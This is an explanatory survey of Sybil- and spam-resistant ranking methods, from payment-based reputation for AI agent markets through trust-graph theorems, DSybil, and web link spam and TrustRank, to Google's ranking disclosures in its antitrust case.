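An operator of fake accounts trying to get past SumUp would start collecting follows, and following an account takes only a click. A payment is harder to obtain or fake because the payer gives up money. Two systems from 2026 rely on payments in markets where AI agents buy data and other services from one another. Many of these agents pay, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, through the x402 protocol, which records each purchase on a public blockchain.

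The number of payments alone proves little. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* In 21.2% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within groups of linked wallets, though some of these may have been a company's ordinary internal bookkeeping. Anyone could reproduce the count for about $355,583 in transaction fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. A payment is a costly link only when the money goes to someone the operator of the fake accounts doesn't control.

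Anduin builds its ratings on this difference. Suppose Ana's agent regularly pays a translation service, and another buyer pays both that service and a weather service. The weather service then becomes a candidate for Ana's agent, with a score that depends on the payments along this route. An operator can push a fake weather service up the list by opening buyer wallets and using them to pay both the translation service and the fake one. The operator gets back the money paid to the fake service, minus a fee, but loses the money paid to the translation service. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Anduin* that the fake service's score cannot exceed what the operator has paid to services that Ana's agent already uses, however many wallets the operator opens. They assume that the operator owns none of those services, so an operator who first ran a cheap and honest translation service could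 get around the limit.

The researchers collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They tested their rules on 813 buyers who later paid an established service for the first time. They measured how often each rule ranked that service first, and calculated how much an operator would have to spend to put a fake service at the top of all 813 lists. They compared the rules with collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending what similar buyers have bought.

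| Rule | Correct first choice | Cost of the top place on all lists | Cost as a share of the buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% |

Strict maximum flow ranks badly because of ties. No service can score more than the buyer has spent with the services it already uses, so several candidates often tie at that maximum. This happened for 78% of the buyers. Even with the best way of weighting payments, the strict rule put the right service first for only 5.4% of them.

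Amplified flow raises the limit on a candidate's score when several other buyers support it. Suppose Ana's agent has paid a translation service $4. One other buyer has paid $8 each to the translation service and a weather service, and another has paid $1 to each. The weather service then scores 4 under the strict rule and 8 under the amplified one. Because the amplified rule lets honest services outscore one another, a fake service has to beat higher scores, which helps explain why this rule costs more to attack.

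Amplified flow thus predicts about as well as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. But that cost, $8,259, is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, so an attack could still pay off if enough of their later spending went to the fake service. An operator can also target only the biggest buyers. Reaching the top of the biggest buyer's list costs $291, and that buyer had spent $12,612. A place among the first 25 on every list costs $554, compared with $50 under collaborative filtering.

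*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies flow limits to payments, because an operator can manipulate a typical rating of an agent in a public registry for a few cents. An agent can pay a seller only if a route of trust links with enough spare capacity, measured in money, connects it to the seller. A $5 payment reserves $5 of capacity on every link of the route. If the buyer reports good service, the system releases the reserved capacity and adds $5 of direct trust from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer reports bad service, the system permanently removes the reserved capacity.

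Suppose two links, each with a capacity of $10, lead from honest agents to an operator's agents. Together, honest agents can then have no more than $20 at risk with the operator at any one moment. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, this exposure stayed the same, while a rule that simply counted good reviews allowed 10,000 times as much.

The limit caps losses at any one moment but not over time. An operator can provide good service for a while, gain capacity from satisfied buyers and then cheat them. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system releases the capacity and the operator can use it again. Hostile buyers can also destroy honest agents' capacity with false complaints. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage to a fixed multiple of what those buyers have paid honest sellers, but the buyers may get some of that money back as refunds. Hostile buyers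 can also tie up capacity by reserving it repeatedly and never reporting.

Honest buyers lose some purchases as well. On a trust graph of 1,055 agents drawn from real Ethereum transactions, AgentValve found a route for only half of the attempted payments, even with its loosest limits on route length. For 44% of attempts, the network lacked the capacity by any route. On denser artificial networks with the same limits, nearly all payments went through. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent.

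## What has been proved about resistance to fake accounts?

Advogato, SumUp and personalized PageRank all start from a trusted account, and a theorem shows why some such starting point is necessary. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied functions that score every account in a network of links. Such a function is Sybil-proof if nobody can open extra accounts and end up owning one that ranks higher than their original account did. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on which account is which. Counting followers is symmetric, and so is PageRank with resets to random pages. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, except one that gives every account the same score and therefore doesn't rank them.

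The proof works by copying the network. Suppose that Farid, one of the six friends, is dishonest, and that a symmetric function ranks Ben above him. Farid opens six new accounts and links them to one another exactly as the six friends are linked. The function cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it must give Farid's new account in Ben's position the same score, and therefore the same rank, as Ben's. If Farid makes 99 copies, he owns at least 99% of the total score.

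Making Ana the seed breaks the symmetry, because her copy isn't a seed. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which functions computed by following paths or flows from a trusted account are Sybil-proof. Suppose each account's score is the maximum flow from Ana to that account, and every link between honest people has a capacity of one. Farid's score is two, since he is friends with Dev and Ema. Any flow to one of his Sybils must cross one of those two friendships, so no Sybil can score more than two either.

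But a thousand Sybils can score two each, because the function calculates the flow to each account separately. Nasrulin and colleagues call this a "parallel attack". Sybil-proofness in this sense protects the ranking of individual accounts but doesn't limit their combined score, which is what matters when accounts vote. SumUp avoids the problem by making all the votes on a post share the same capacity. By contrast, personalized PageRank gives a closed group a total score that doesn't depend on the number of Sybils, but a single Sybil in a loop can more than triple the main account's score.

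Researchers have since argued about which attacks a function can be expected to stop. In 2011, Seuken and Parkes showed that functions with three particular properties cannot prevent "strongly beneficial" attacks, which roughly means attacks that yield unlimited benefits for a limited amount of honest work. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues proved that this result does not hold under a more rigorous definition of benefit. They also proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks, which are stronger than Cheng and Friedman's results.

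### What an attacker must pay

Farach-Colton and colleagues measure resistance by the attacker's cost. In their model, an attacker can open any number of accounts for free and change the outgoing links of every account they own. The attacker cannot take over accounts in a trusted set T. Taking over any other existing account costs money or effort, and a cost function C assigns a cost to each account outside T. These costs add up to 1, as do the scores of all accounts.

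Suppose the attacker buys a set of accounts P and adds a set S of new ones. A ranking f is σ-spam resistant if there is a cost function for which

C(P) / f(S ∪ P) ≥ σ

whatever the attacker buys and however they arrange the links. In words, σ is the least that the attacker pays for each unit of score. If σ is 0.15, someone who buys accounts worth 1% of the total price can get at most 6.7% of the total score.

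The copying argument also works here, without requiring symmetry. If two separate copies of a network are placed side by side, their scores add up to 1, so one copy gets at least half. If the ranking ignores the trusted set T, that copy could equally be the attacker's, and the attacker would have at least half the score without buying anything. Every ranking that ignores T therefore has zero spam resistance, even if it treats some names differently from others.

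Personalized PageRank with a trusted seed is ε-spam resistant because a captured account's gain is limited to 1/ε. Pricing each account in proportion to its score before the attack is enough to prove this. In the four-account network from earlier, x had a score of 0.089 out of the 0.508 that the three untrusted accounts held together, so its price is 0.175. The operator of x raised the group's score to 0.394, and so paid 0.44 per unit, well above the minimum of ε = 0.15. Farach-Colton and colleagues also show that this minimum is nearly exact, because in a large network where everyone links to everyone, an attacker can always find an account that costs little more than ε per unit of score.

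The definition requires only that a suitable cost function exists. Farach-Colton and colleagues say that high spam resistance gives a service a way to make spammers pay, but does not guarantee that they always will. If the seed links to only a few accounts, those accounts need high prices even if nobody else trusts them. A service could raise their prices by having staff watch them and remove any that a spammer appears to have taken over.

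The model sells only whole accounts, not single links such as an accepted friend request.

### What an accurate ranking would look like

A ranking that gives a score only to trusted accounts, which Farach-Colton and colleagues call SuperTrust, has unbounded spam resistance, since the attacker never gets any score. It is also nearly useless, because it ignores everyone the service hasn't checked. To measure this failing, the researchers define distortion. They compare a ranking with the share of time that a random walk without resets would spend on each account, before any attack. If R(v) is that share and x(v) is the score that the ranking gives account v, then

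Distortion = the largest value, over all accounts v, of max(x(v)/R(v), R(v)/x(v))

A perfect ranking has a distortion of 1. If one account gets half or twice the score it should, the distortion is at least 2. Ratios between tiny scores mean little, so the definition first raises every score below a threshold to that threshold, which is at most the average score.

Personalized PageRank does badly on this measure because its seed always holds at least ε of the total score. In a network of a million accounts that all link to one another, each account should have a millionth of the total. With ε = 0.15, the seed has at least 0.15 of it, so the distortion is at least 150,000.

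Random resets can cause nearly as much distortion without any attacker. Suppose half of all pages are so obscure that a walk without resets almost never reaches them, and all of them link to one equally obscure page. That page should score almost nothing, but with ε = 0.15 it gets at least 6% of the total score, because half of all random resets land on the obscure pages and the next step usually follows their link to it.

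### Taking the lowest of several scores

Farach-Colton and colleagues propose Min-PPR to reduce distortion without giving up spam resistance. It runs personalized PageRank once from each of k seeds, keeps each account's lowest score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Most of the error in personalized PageRank is a spike in scores around the seed. If the seeds are far apart, each account near one seed gets a reasonable score from another, so taking the minimum removes the spikes.

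In a network of 1,000 accounts that all link to one another, with two seeds and ε = 0.15, the first seed scores 0.151 in the first run and every other account scores 0.00085. In the second run, the two seeds' scores are swapped. Every account's lowest score across the two runs, including each seed's, is therefore 0.00085, and after rescaling each account has exactly 0.001, as it should.

The researchers chose the minimum over the median because the rescaled minimum of several PageRanks is always a PageRank with the same ε, with resets to some other mix of accounts. The median may be a PageRank only with an ε above one half, and a higher ε makes a ranking depend more on where the resets land and less on the links.

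Min-PPR's guarantees apply only to fast-mixing networks. Between two resets, a walk must have time to forget where it started, or the accounts near the seed will keep too much of the score. If the mixing time is T steps in a network of n accounts, and the service draws k seeds at random from any PageRank of the network, then with probability at least 1 − n/4ᵏ the distortion is at most

1 + 210 × ε × δ × T × log₂ n

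where δ is at least 1 and sets the threshold for tiny scores at 1/nᵟ. The theorem also requires ε to be so small that the added term is at most 1. The spam resistance is at least ε/3k.

| Ranking | Spam resistance | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank with random resets | Zero | Can grow in proportion to n |
| Personalized PageRank | ε | At least εn if everyone links to everyone |
| SuperTrust | Unbounded | Very high in most cases |
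| Min-PPR, in a fast-mixing network | At least ε/3k | Close to 1 for most choices of seeds, if ε is small enough |

Min-PPR's constants are poor, although it looks best in the table. For a million accounts, 15 seeds give a 99.9% chance of low distortion. With a mixing time of 20 steps, ε can be at most about 0.000012, which gives a guaranteed spam resistance of about 0.00000027. An account of average price costs a millionth of the total price of all accounts, so the theorem does not rule out that someone who buys one such account gets the entire score. For a billion accounts, 20 seeds and a mixing time of 30 steps, the theorem limits the same buyer to about 1% of the score, which is still about ten million times the average share.

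Worst-case proofs often have loose constants, and Min-PPR may do much better in practice. But some of the weakness is real, because with an ε of 0.000012, a closed group of Sybils multiplies the trust that enters it by about 84,000.

A service must also fix ε before it looks at the network, using a rough estimate of the number of real accounts. If it lowered ε as the network grew, an attacker could make the walks longer just by opening accounts.

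### MeritRank's weaker aim

MeritRank accepts that attackers will profit from Sybils and tries to limit the profit. Nasrulin and colleagues designed it for online organizations that pay members according to their reputation. Members rate one another's work, and these ratings form the trust graph. In symbols, their condition for Sybil tolerance is

ω⁺/ω⁻ ≤ c as the number of Sybils grows without limit

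Here ω⁺ is the Sybils' total score after the attack, excluding the attacker's main account, and ω⁻ is the score the attacker's accounts earned through honest work.

The researchers combine several rules to achieve this:

- Each member's ratings count only relative to all the ratings that member has given. This stops the parallel attack, because rating more Sybils only divides the same trust into smaller parts.
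- Transitivity decay ends each walk with probability α at every step. It has the same effect as the reset probability.
- Connectivity decay multiplies an account's score by 1 − β if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through one particular account.
- Epoch decay reduces the weight of old reputation or old ratings each week, so that an attacker cannot live off links made long ago.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested the rules on 153 weeks of forum activity at MakerDAO, an organization that runs a digital currency, with 2,057 members. The seed was an artificial account linked to the ten members with the highest reputation. The attacker was one of these ten, which made the test severe. Transitivity decay limited the attacker's gain even as the number of Sybils grew, and random walks protected better than maximum flow. Adding connectivity decay lowered the gain further.

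Epoch decay made the attack more profitable because it gives new ratings more weight than old ones, and an attacker can add new fake accounts every week.

Stronger decay also makes the ranking less informative. In most of the tests α was at least 0.4, and at that value only 8% of walks follow five links before they end. Connectivity decay changed honest members' scores less, but it lowers the score of anyone whose trust comes through a single contact, including most newcomers and the village choir with one outside friendship. MeritRank's evidence also differs in kind from Min-PPR's, since the researchers defined the limit formally but used simulations, not a proof, to show that the combined rules meet it.

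### Learning whom to trust from past recommendations

Even a perfect limit on Sybils per attack edge may be too weak to protect a vote. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* (2009) that often at most 1% of users vote on any one item. Suppose a million people have ten links each and an attacker takes over 1,000 of their accounts, creating 10,000 attack edges. With one vote per attack edge, the Sybils can match the 1% who vote, who number 10,000. The researchers therefore stopped using the trust graph and let each user learn from experience which voters to trust.

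DSybil works separately for each user, here Ana. Every other account starts with no trust. For each choice, such as which news story to read next, DSybil adds up the trust of the accounts that voted for each story:

1. If the voters for any story have a total trust of at least one unit, DSybil calls the story "overwhelming" and recommends it. If there are several such stories, it can pick any of them.
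2. If there is no overwhelming story, it recommends one at random.
3. Ana reads the story and reports whether it was good.
4. If it was bad, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
5. If it was good but not overwhelming, DSybil first shares half a unit of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
6. If it was good and overwhelming, nobody's trust changes.

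Without the last rule, Sybils could all build up a lot of trust by voting for stories that were sure to be recommended anyway, and then each use it to push one bad story.

The guarantee depends on people whose taste resembles Ana's, whom Yu and colleagues call guides. Let D be the smallest number of guides who have between them voted for a fraction f of the good stories. Let p be the share of stories that are good, and let W and M be the largest numbers of honest and Sybil voters on any one story. The expected number of bad stories that Ana reads is then at most

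(1 + 2p)/(p × f) × D × log₂(4(W + M))

with the logarithm rounded up. Suppose half the stories are good, five guides cover 60% of them, and up to 1,000 honest people vote on each. With 10,000 Sybil voters per story, Ana reads at most 533 bad stories on average. With ten billion, the limit is 1,200. If she reads 20 stories a day, that is about a sixth of what she reads in a year.

No method can do much better. Yu and colleagues prove that when half the stories are good, an attacker can make any algorithm recommend at least ½ × D × log₂ M bad ones, with the logarithm rounded down. In the example with ten billion Sybil voters, that is about 83 bad stories.

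A small D is plausible because a few people vote far more than others. In a year of Digg data up to July 2008, with 36,103 stories and 44.7 million votes, fewer than five guides covered 60% of the stories, even if only one user in a hundred shared Ana's taste. If everyone had voted equally often, the same coverage would have taken at least 240 guides. In tests on the same data with ten billion Sybil voters per story, about 12% of recommendations were bad. This fell to 6% if Ana had used DSybil for a day before the attack, and to 4% if she had used it for a month.

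An attacker can still gain by voting honestly for a while. If Sybils vote for a good story that isn't yet overwhelming, and Ana reads it, they gain trust, which they can later pool to make a bad story overwhelming. But they lose at least half a unit of trust on each bad story and can gain only a limited amount from each good one, so one good story gives them enough trust for only a few bad ones. The number of such good stories is also limited, because reading them also raises the trust of the guides, whose votes will soon be enough to make stories overwhelming.

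Sybils can slow this down with what Yu and colleagues call a "choking attack". They vote for a good story that several guides support and make it overwhelming, so the guides gain nothing from it, though Ana still gets a good story.

The guarantee no longer holds if a feed sorts posts by the total trust of their voters instead of choosing at random. Yu and colleagues describe an attack in which all M Sybils first vote for good stories until Ana reads one, which gives each Sybil a tiny amount of trust. In every later round, W + 1 Sybils vote for a bad story and outvote the W honest people, who each have no more trust than a Sybil. With ten billion Sybils and 1,000 honest voters, this could produce about ten million bad recommendations instead of 1,200.

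DSybil also needs Ana to judge each story as good or bad. Yu and colleagues suggest that a service could infer her judgment from the time she spends reading, but this would bring back a signal used in engagement optimization. A single ranking for everyone would need one judge whose taste all readers shared.

### A guarantee for every honest group

DSybil works best when Ana can hear from the same guides repeatedly. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) covers communities where only a handful of people know anything useful about a given decision. In each round, two users have a chance to interact, and each would gain or lose up to ρ by interacting. One of the two can instead be an item, such as a film or a news article, that gains and loses nothing. A central program decides whether the interaction should go ahead.

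The program keeps a table with a probability for every pair, each starting at 1. After each interaction, it uses the reported gain or loss to work out which pairs to bring together more often and which to keep apart. It changes the table in small steps, so that groups whose members benefit from one another separate from those who exploit them.

Take any group H of honest users, together with the items that are good for them. Let OPT(H) be what they would have gained if they had known one another from the start and interacted only within the group. After T rounds among N users, Christiano proves that their expected gain is at least

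OPT(H) − O(ρ × ∛(N × T²))

The O means "at most some constant times". The bound holds for every honest group at once, so people with incompatible tastes can share one system. If T/N is k, each dishonest user can cause the honest ones a total loss of at most the order of ρ × k^(2/3). The bound on the loss per interaction halves when k is eight times larger. Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce the total loss below the order of ρ × √(N × T).

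This holds however the dishonest users behave, even if they act well for years before they cheat. But the permitted loss never stops growing, and it grows much faster with the number of Sybils than in DSybil. T includes every interaction, even those that Sybils invent among themselves. If an attacker makes both N and T a thousand times larger, the permitted loss also becomes a thousand times larger, whereas in DSybil a thousandfold increase in Sybil voters adds only about ten to the logarithm.

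Christiano acknowledges that the bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker from creating Sybils. He suggests that new users could pay a deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user, and get it back if the interaction went well.

The system also needs users to report their gain or loss honestly after every interaction, though they can profit by understating their gains. It assumes that interactions happen one at a time. Christiano estimates that, in plausible cases, the proven bound becomes useful only after tens of thousands of interactions per user, and that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds. Even then, the program would decide only whether Ana should read a proposed article, not which of a hundred articles she should read first.

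### An honest seed and a real price

In DSybil, trust starts from Ana's own judgment, so she doesn't need to find an honest seed. Rankings based on a trust graph require someone to choose one, and the theorems define the trusted set as accounts that the attacker cannot own. Choosing a dishonest seed can do serious harm. If a service divides the resets of personalized PageRank equally among ten seeds, and one of them is dishonest and links only to its own Sybils, that seed and its Sybils hold at least a tenth of all trust.

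Under Min-PPR, the same dishonest seed could take the whole total score. Walks that start from it never reach an honest account, so every honest account's lowest score is zero. If walks from the other seeds can reach the dishonest seed, it and its Sybils keep scores above zero, and rescaling gives them the whole total. Taking the minimum protects against unrepresentative seeds but makes every seed a single point of failure.

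The proofs also don't establish how much an account or an attack edge costs. Farach-Colton and colleagues express prices as shares of a total, so their theorems hold whether the whole network would sell for a thousand dollars or a billion. Similarly, SumUp's average of about one bogus vote per attack edge can be converted into money only if the cost of an attack edge is known.

Real prices may also have little to do with trust. Suppose stolen passwords cost the same for every account in a network of a million people. An attacker would buy the accounts nearest the seed. An account with 0.1% of all trust would cost a millionth of the price of all the accounts together and, with ε = 0.15, could bring in up to 0.67% of all trust. The attacker would pay as little as 0.00015 per unit of score, a thousandth of the theorem's minimum for prices that follow trust.

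## What happened when the web was ranked by links?

The web is the longest test of link-based ranking against attackers who profit from manipulating it. Pages near the top of search results attract customers, so people have been building fake sites to get there since the 1990s. Their usual method is a Sybil attack that uses pages instead of accounts. They create a set of pages, called a link farm, that link to one another to raise their rank.

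### How a link farm pays

*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out the best link farm for a spammer who wants one page, the target, to rank as high as possible. The spammer also owns k supporting pages. Each links only to the target, and the target links only to them. If the spammer can get links from other people's sites, for example by posting on an unmoderated message board, those links should point directly to the target.

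Let p be the target's PageRank, b the PageRank of each supporting page, N the number of pages on the web, and λ the score that arrives at the target from outside at each step. A supporting page gets its share of the random resets and an equal part of what the target passes on:

b = ε/N + (1 − ε) × p/k

The target gets the outside score, its own share of the resets, and most of what the supporting pages hold:

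p = λ + ε/N + (1 − ε) × k × b

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

p = [λ + ε(1 + (1 − ε)k)/N] / (1 − (1 − ε)²)

With ε = 0.15, the divisor is 0.2775, so the farm multiplies outside score by 3.6, as the loop of two accounts did earlier. (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina measure λ before deducting the 15% lost to resets, so their multiplier is 3.06.) Each supporting page adds another 0.46/N, a little under half the score of an average page.

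Suppose the seller of counterfeit pills builds a farm of 1,000 pages to support a target page. Even with no links from the rest of the web, the target gets 460 times the average score, and with 10,000 supporting pages it gets about 4,600 times the average. Only time and the cost of domain names and hosting limit the size of the farm. A link from outside lets the seller build fewer pages. If a page with 100 times the average score has ten links, each link passes on 8.5 times the average, which helps the target as much as 67 supporting pages would.

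Spammers can gain more by cooperating. Two spammers with 1,000 supporting pages each can link their targets to each other and drop the links back to the supporting pages. Each target's score then rises from 460 to 851 times the average, because the targets no longer pass any score back to the supporting pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also consider ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 supporting pages, whose targets all link to one another. By their formula, the smallest farm's target rises from 460 to about 4,150 times the average, and the largest farm's from about 4,600 to 5,200.

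All of this depends on the ε/N that random resets give every page. If resets lead only to seeds outside the farm, that term disappears from both equations and leaves

p = λ / (1 − (1 − ε)²)

Here λ includes only score that started at a seed. The seller with no outside links gets no score, however many pages the farm has. A seller with outside links still gets the multiplier of 3.6 with one supporting page, and a second adds nothing.

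The difference between the two formulas can also expose a farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compute each page's score twice, once with random resets and once with resets only to known good pages. The share of the score lost in the second calculation is called the page's relative spam mass. For example, if a farm has 1,000 supporting pages and receives outside score worth ten times the average page's, and that outside score stays the same in both calculations, the target falls from 496 to 36 times the average, a loss of 93%. In an index of 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had collected by August 2003, this method flagged 25,000 sites, about 95% of which were targets of very large farms.

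But the method finds only spammers who rely on their own pages. If the same farm received 1,000 times the average score from outside pages, its target would lose only 11% of its score.

### TrustRank

The best-known attempt to use seeds on the web is TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) introduced in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*. It is personalized PageRank with reviewed sites as seeds, and it assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The researchers knew of exceptions. Spammers post links on message boards, and some build a "honey pot", a site that offers something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, but also contains hidden links to spam. Honest people link to the manual and so pass trust to the spam.

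The seeds had to reach as much of the web as possible through links. To find candidates, the researchers ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favors sites whose links lead to many others, and took the 25,000 highest-scoring sites. Many of these were spam, because spammers had copied the whole of the Open Directory, a large catalog of websites, and each copy linked to a great many sites. The researchers removed every site that the major web directories didn't list, which left about 7,900, then inspected the top 1,250 by hand and accepted only 178. Each seed had to be free of spam and run by a clearly identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

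Trust then spread from the 178 seeds for 20 rounds with ε = 0.15. To test the result, the researchers sorted all 31 million sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score. The first group had 86 sites and the last had five million. They drew 50 sites from each group, and Gyöngyi, who had watched professional spam reviewers at work, judged them by hand. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, with 613 good and 135 spam. They then sorted all 31 million sites again by TrustRank, into groups of the same sizes.

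Under PageRank, spam made up almost a fifth of the second group and half of the ninth and tenth, while the top five groups under TrustRank had virtually none. TrustRank moved spam sites from PageRank's second group down seven groups on average, and reputable sites mostly stayed where they were.

Lower in the ranking, TrustRank was much less effective. A search engine that kept only the ten most trusted groups would have kept 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sites it kept would have been spam, compared with 18% in the whole sample. By these figures, it would have kept about 55 of the 135 spam sites. TrustRank also can't separate good from bad among sites that nobody links to, since they all have zero trust. AltaVista's index had 13 million such sites, more than a third of the total. This did little harm to search results because those sites would have ranked low anyway.

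The test is also limited because in August 2003 spammers were building link farms to fool PageRank and had no reason to seek links near TrustRank's seeds. The results therefore show only how well trust exposes attackers who are not trying to gain it. The choice of seeds also matters, because pages near them receive more trust. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) found that the method favored larger communities, and proposed dividing the seeds by topic and calculating trust separately for each.

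### Working backward from bad pages

TrustRank is good at confirming that well-known sites are honest, but a low score may mean only that a site is obscure. Anti-Trust Rank, a method from 2006, looks for spam directly. It uses known spam pages as seeds and passes distrust from each page to the pages that link to it. If good pages seldom link to spam, the pages that do are probably spam too.

Its designers compared it with TrustRank on 18.5 million pages from a 2002 crawl of British sites, with 40 seeds for each method. They compared lists of the most distrusted pages with lists of the least trusted, at lengths from ten to 100,000 pages. The most distrusted pages included a larger share of spam at every length. The spam among them also had more than six times as much PageRank on average, so people were more likely to see it and finding it was more useful.

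The comparison gave Anti-Trust Rank an advantage. TrustRank is meant to identify good pages, and the pages it ranks lowest are mostly just far from a trusted seed page. Anti-Trust Rank's designers also counted a page as spam if its address contained a word such as "viagra" or "casino", without reading the page, and they drew their spam seeds from the pages this rule flagged.

Distrust is weaker than trust against a spammer who knows the method. Once a reviewer identifies the page that a link farm promotes, distrust spreads to every page in the farm that links to it. But spammers choose their own outgoing links, so a new farm escapes suspicion as long as none of its pages leads to known spam. Spammers can't get trust by choosing their own links, because it has to come from somebody else. A spammer can also give an honest message board some distrust by posting a link to a known spam page there.

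SpamRank, from 2005, needs no seeds. It examines where each page's PageRank comes from. The supporters of an honestly popular page should range from a great many obscure pages to a handful of famous ones, in much the same proportions as on the web at large. The supporting pages in a link farm tend to be alike. When a page's supporters depart from the expected pattern, SpamRank penalizes each of them. It then runs personalized PageRank with resets to the penalized pages and flags the highest-scoring pages as suspected spam.

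Among 31 million pages from German sites in 2004, the most suspicious groups contained a lot of spam, but more than half of the pages the designers sampled from them were legitimate. Most of the legitimate pages belonged to forums, online shops and archives, whose page templates create thousands of near-identical links. The designers also found spam hard to define. When they judged the same 100 pages separately, their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

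Cheng and Friedman's theorem also applies to a method without seeds. The SpamRank paper acknowledges that the method could not tell a complete copy of the web from the original. A spammer would need much less than a complete copy, since a farm with the right mixture of large and small pages would go undetected. SpamRank passes suspicion forward along links, so a spammer could also make a competitor look guilty by pointing an easily detected farm at it.

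These ideas did find a use in larger systems. Gan and Suel (2007), in *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure*, mention that some search engines were believed at the time to trace links back from known spam. They added link information to machine-learning classifiers. When spammers respond to a new defense, a classifier can learn from fresh examples of spam, whereas a formula such as TrustRank's stays the same until someone redesigns it.

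### Links for sale

When resets go to trusted seeds, a spammer can gain only by raising λ, which means getting links from pages that already have trust. The simplest way is to pay the owners of those pages. A spammer can also hijack a page, either by posting on it or by breaking into the site, or buy a domain name that its owner has let expire. Other sites' links to the old pages often remain for years, and the buyer inherits them. In a trust graph, each inherited link becomes an attack edge, even though nobody decided to trust the new owner.

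A private blog network combines this trick with a link farm. Its operator buys many expired domains, puts a plausible blog on each, and links them all to a target. Under TrustRank, an ordinary supporting page beyond the first adds nothing. But an expired domain that still receives trust μ from outside at each step passes on 85% of it, which the farm multiplies by 3.6, so the target gains 3.06μ. The total gain depends on how much trust the supporting pages inherit, not on their number.

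Google has fought bought links largely with measures aimed at the links themselves. Its staff penalize some sites by hand. In April 2012, Google launched Penguin, an algorithm that demoted sites that took part in link schemes. This created a risk that people would buy bad links to get their competitors demoted. Since September 2016, Penguin has mostly discounted suspicious links instead of demoting the sites they lead to. In December 2022, Google began using SpamBrain, its machine-learning system for detecting spam, to find both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on. Since March 2024, its spam policies have also banned buying expired domains mainly to manipulate rankings, and mass-producing pages for the same purpose, whether people or software write them.

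These measures try to find attack edges and cancel them. Trust propagation limits the value of an attack edge without finding it, but that helps little if good links are cheap. Suppose a bought link costs $20 and brings the seller of counterfeit pills $50 in extra sales a month. The seller will keep buying links until the price rises or Google starts ignoring them.

### What Google disclosed in court

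Google rarely explains how it ranks pages, but it had to disclose some details when the US government sued it for monopolizing search. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024, then held hearings on what it should have to share with competitors. One exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), contains notes from a conversation with an engineer who had started Google's page quality team. According to the notes, PageRank is "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source", and Google uses it as an input to its page quality score.

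That is much closer to TrustRank than to the PageRank of 1998, in which a reset could lead to any page. A "known good source" is effectively a seed. The notes leave out how Google measures the distance, who chooses the sources and how much the result counts.

PageRank is probably a modest part of Google's ranking. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google uses more than 100 raw signals, and PageRank is one of several that feed into quality. The judge's September 2025 opinion, quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, cites testimony by Google's expert James Allan that "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself". PPC Land reports that some readers wondered whether "most" referred to the number of inputs or their weight. Google also had a reason to stress the point, because the judge was deciding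 how much data from its users Google would have to hand over.

Kim listed three fundamental signals of whether a page is relevant to a search: the links that point to it, the words on it, and how long people who clicked on it stayed before returning to the results. A system called Navboost records how often people clicked each page for each search over the most recent 13 months. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need more than 17 years to collect as much data, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). Newer ranking models, which can match a search to a page that uses different words, learn from search logs and from the scores that human raters give to results.

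Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* quotes a 2016 presentation by Google's staff: "we hardly look at documents. We look at people." If people reacted well to a page, Google took it to be good. That was before language models, and Google's software can now judge a page's text far better.

But Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what serves users. Clicks also reinforce the existing ranking. In an example from the notes, two links for "currency conversion" may be equally good, but the first gets more clicks because it is first. An early signal that compared clicks with the number of times a link had appeared made this bias worse, until an engineer found a way to correct for position.

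So the most successful ranking system to grow out of PageRank still relies on clicks, a form of engagement. This makes sense for search because a page's trust score is the same for every search, so it can't show whether a trusted page about floods answers a question about flood insurance. Clicks and the words on the page help show that.

### Content farms and AI-written pages

Content farms are the clearest example of the limits of ranking by links. These large sites published cheap articles on every subject people searched for, so that they could show ads to the searchers. Kim recalled that some paid students 50 cents per article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak explained that Google had judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, and that content farms forced its engineers to develop new signals. Google started its page quality team in response,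 around 2008.

Trust propagation has no obvious defence against this attack, because a content farm doesn't need to be a link farm. Once a large site has some real links from other sites, its menus and article lists pass score to its new pages, whatever those pages contain. A trusted newspaper that started to publish junk would pass on trust in the same way. Detecting the junk requires looking at the pages themselves or at how people react to them.

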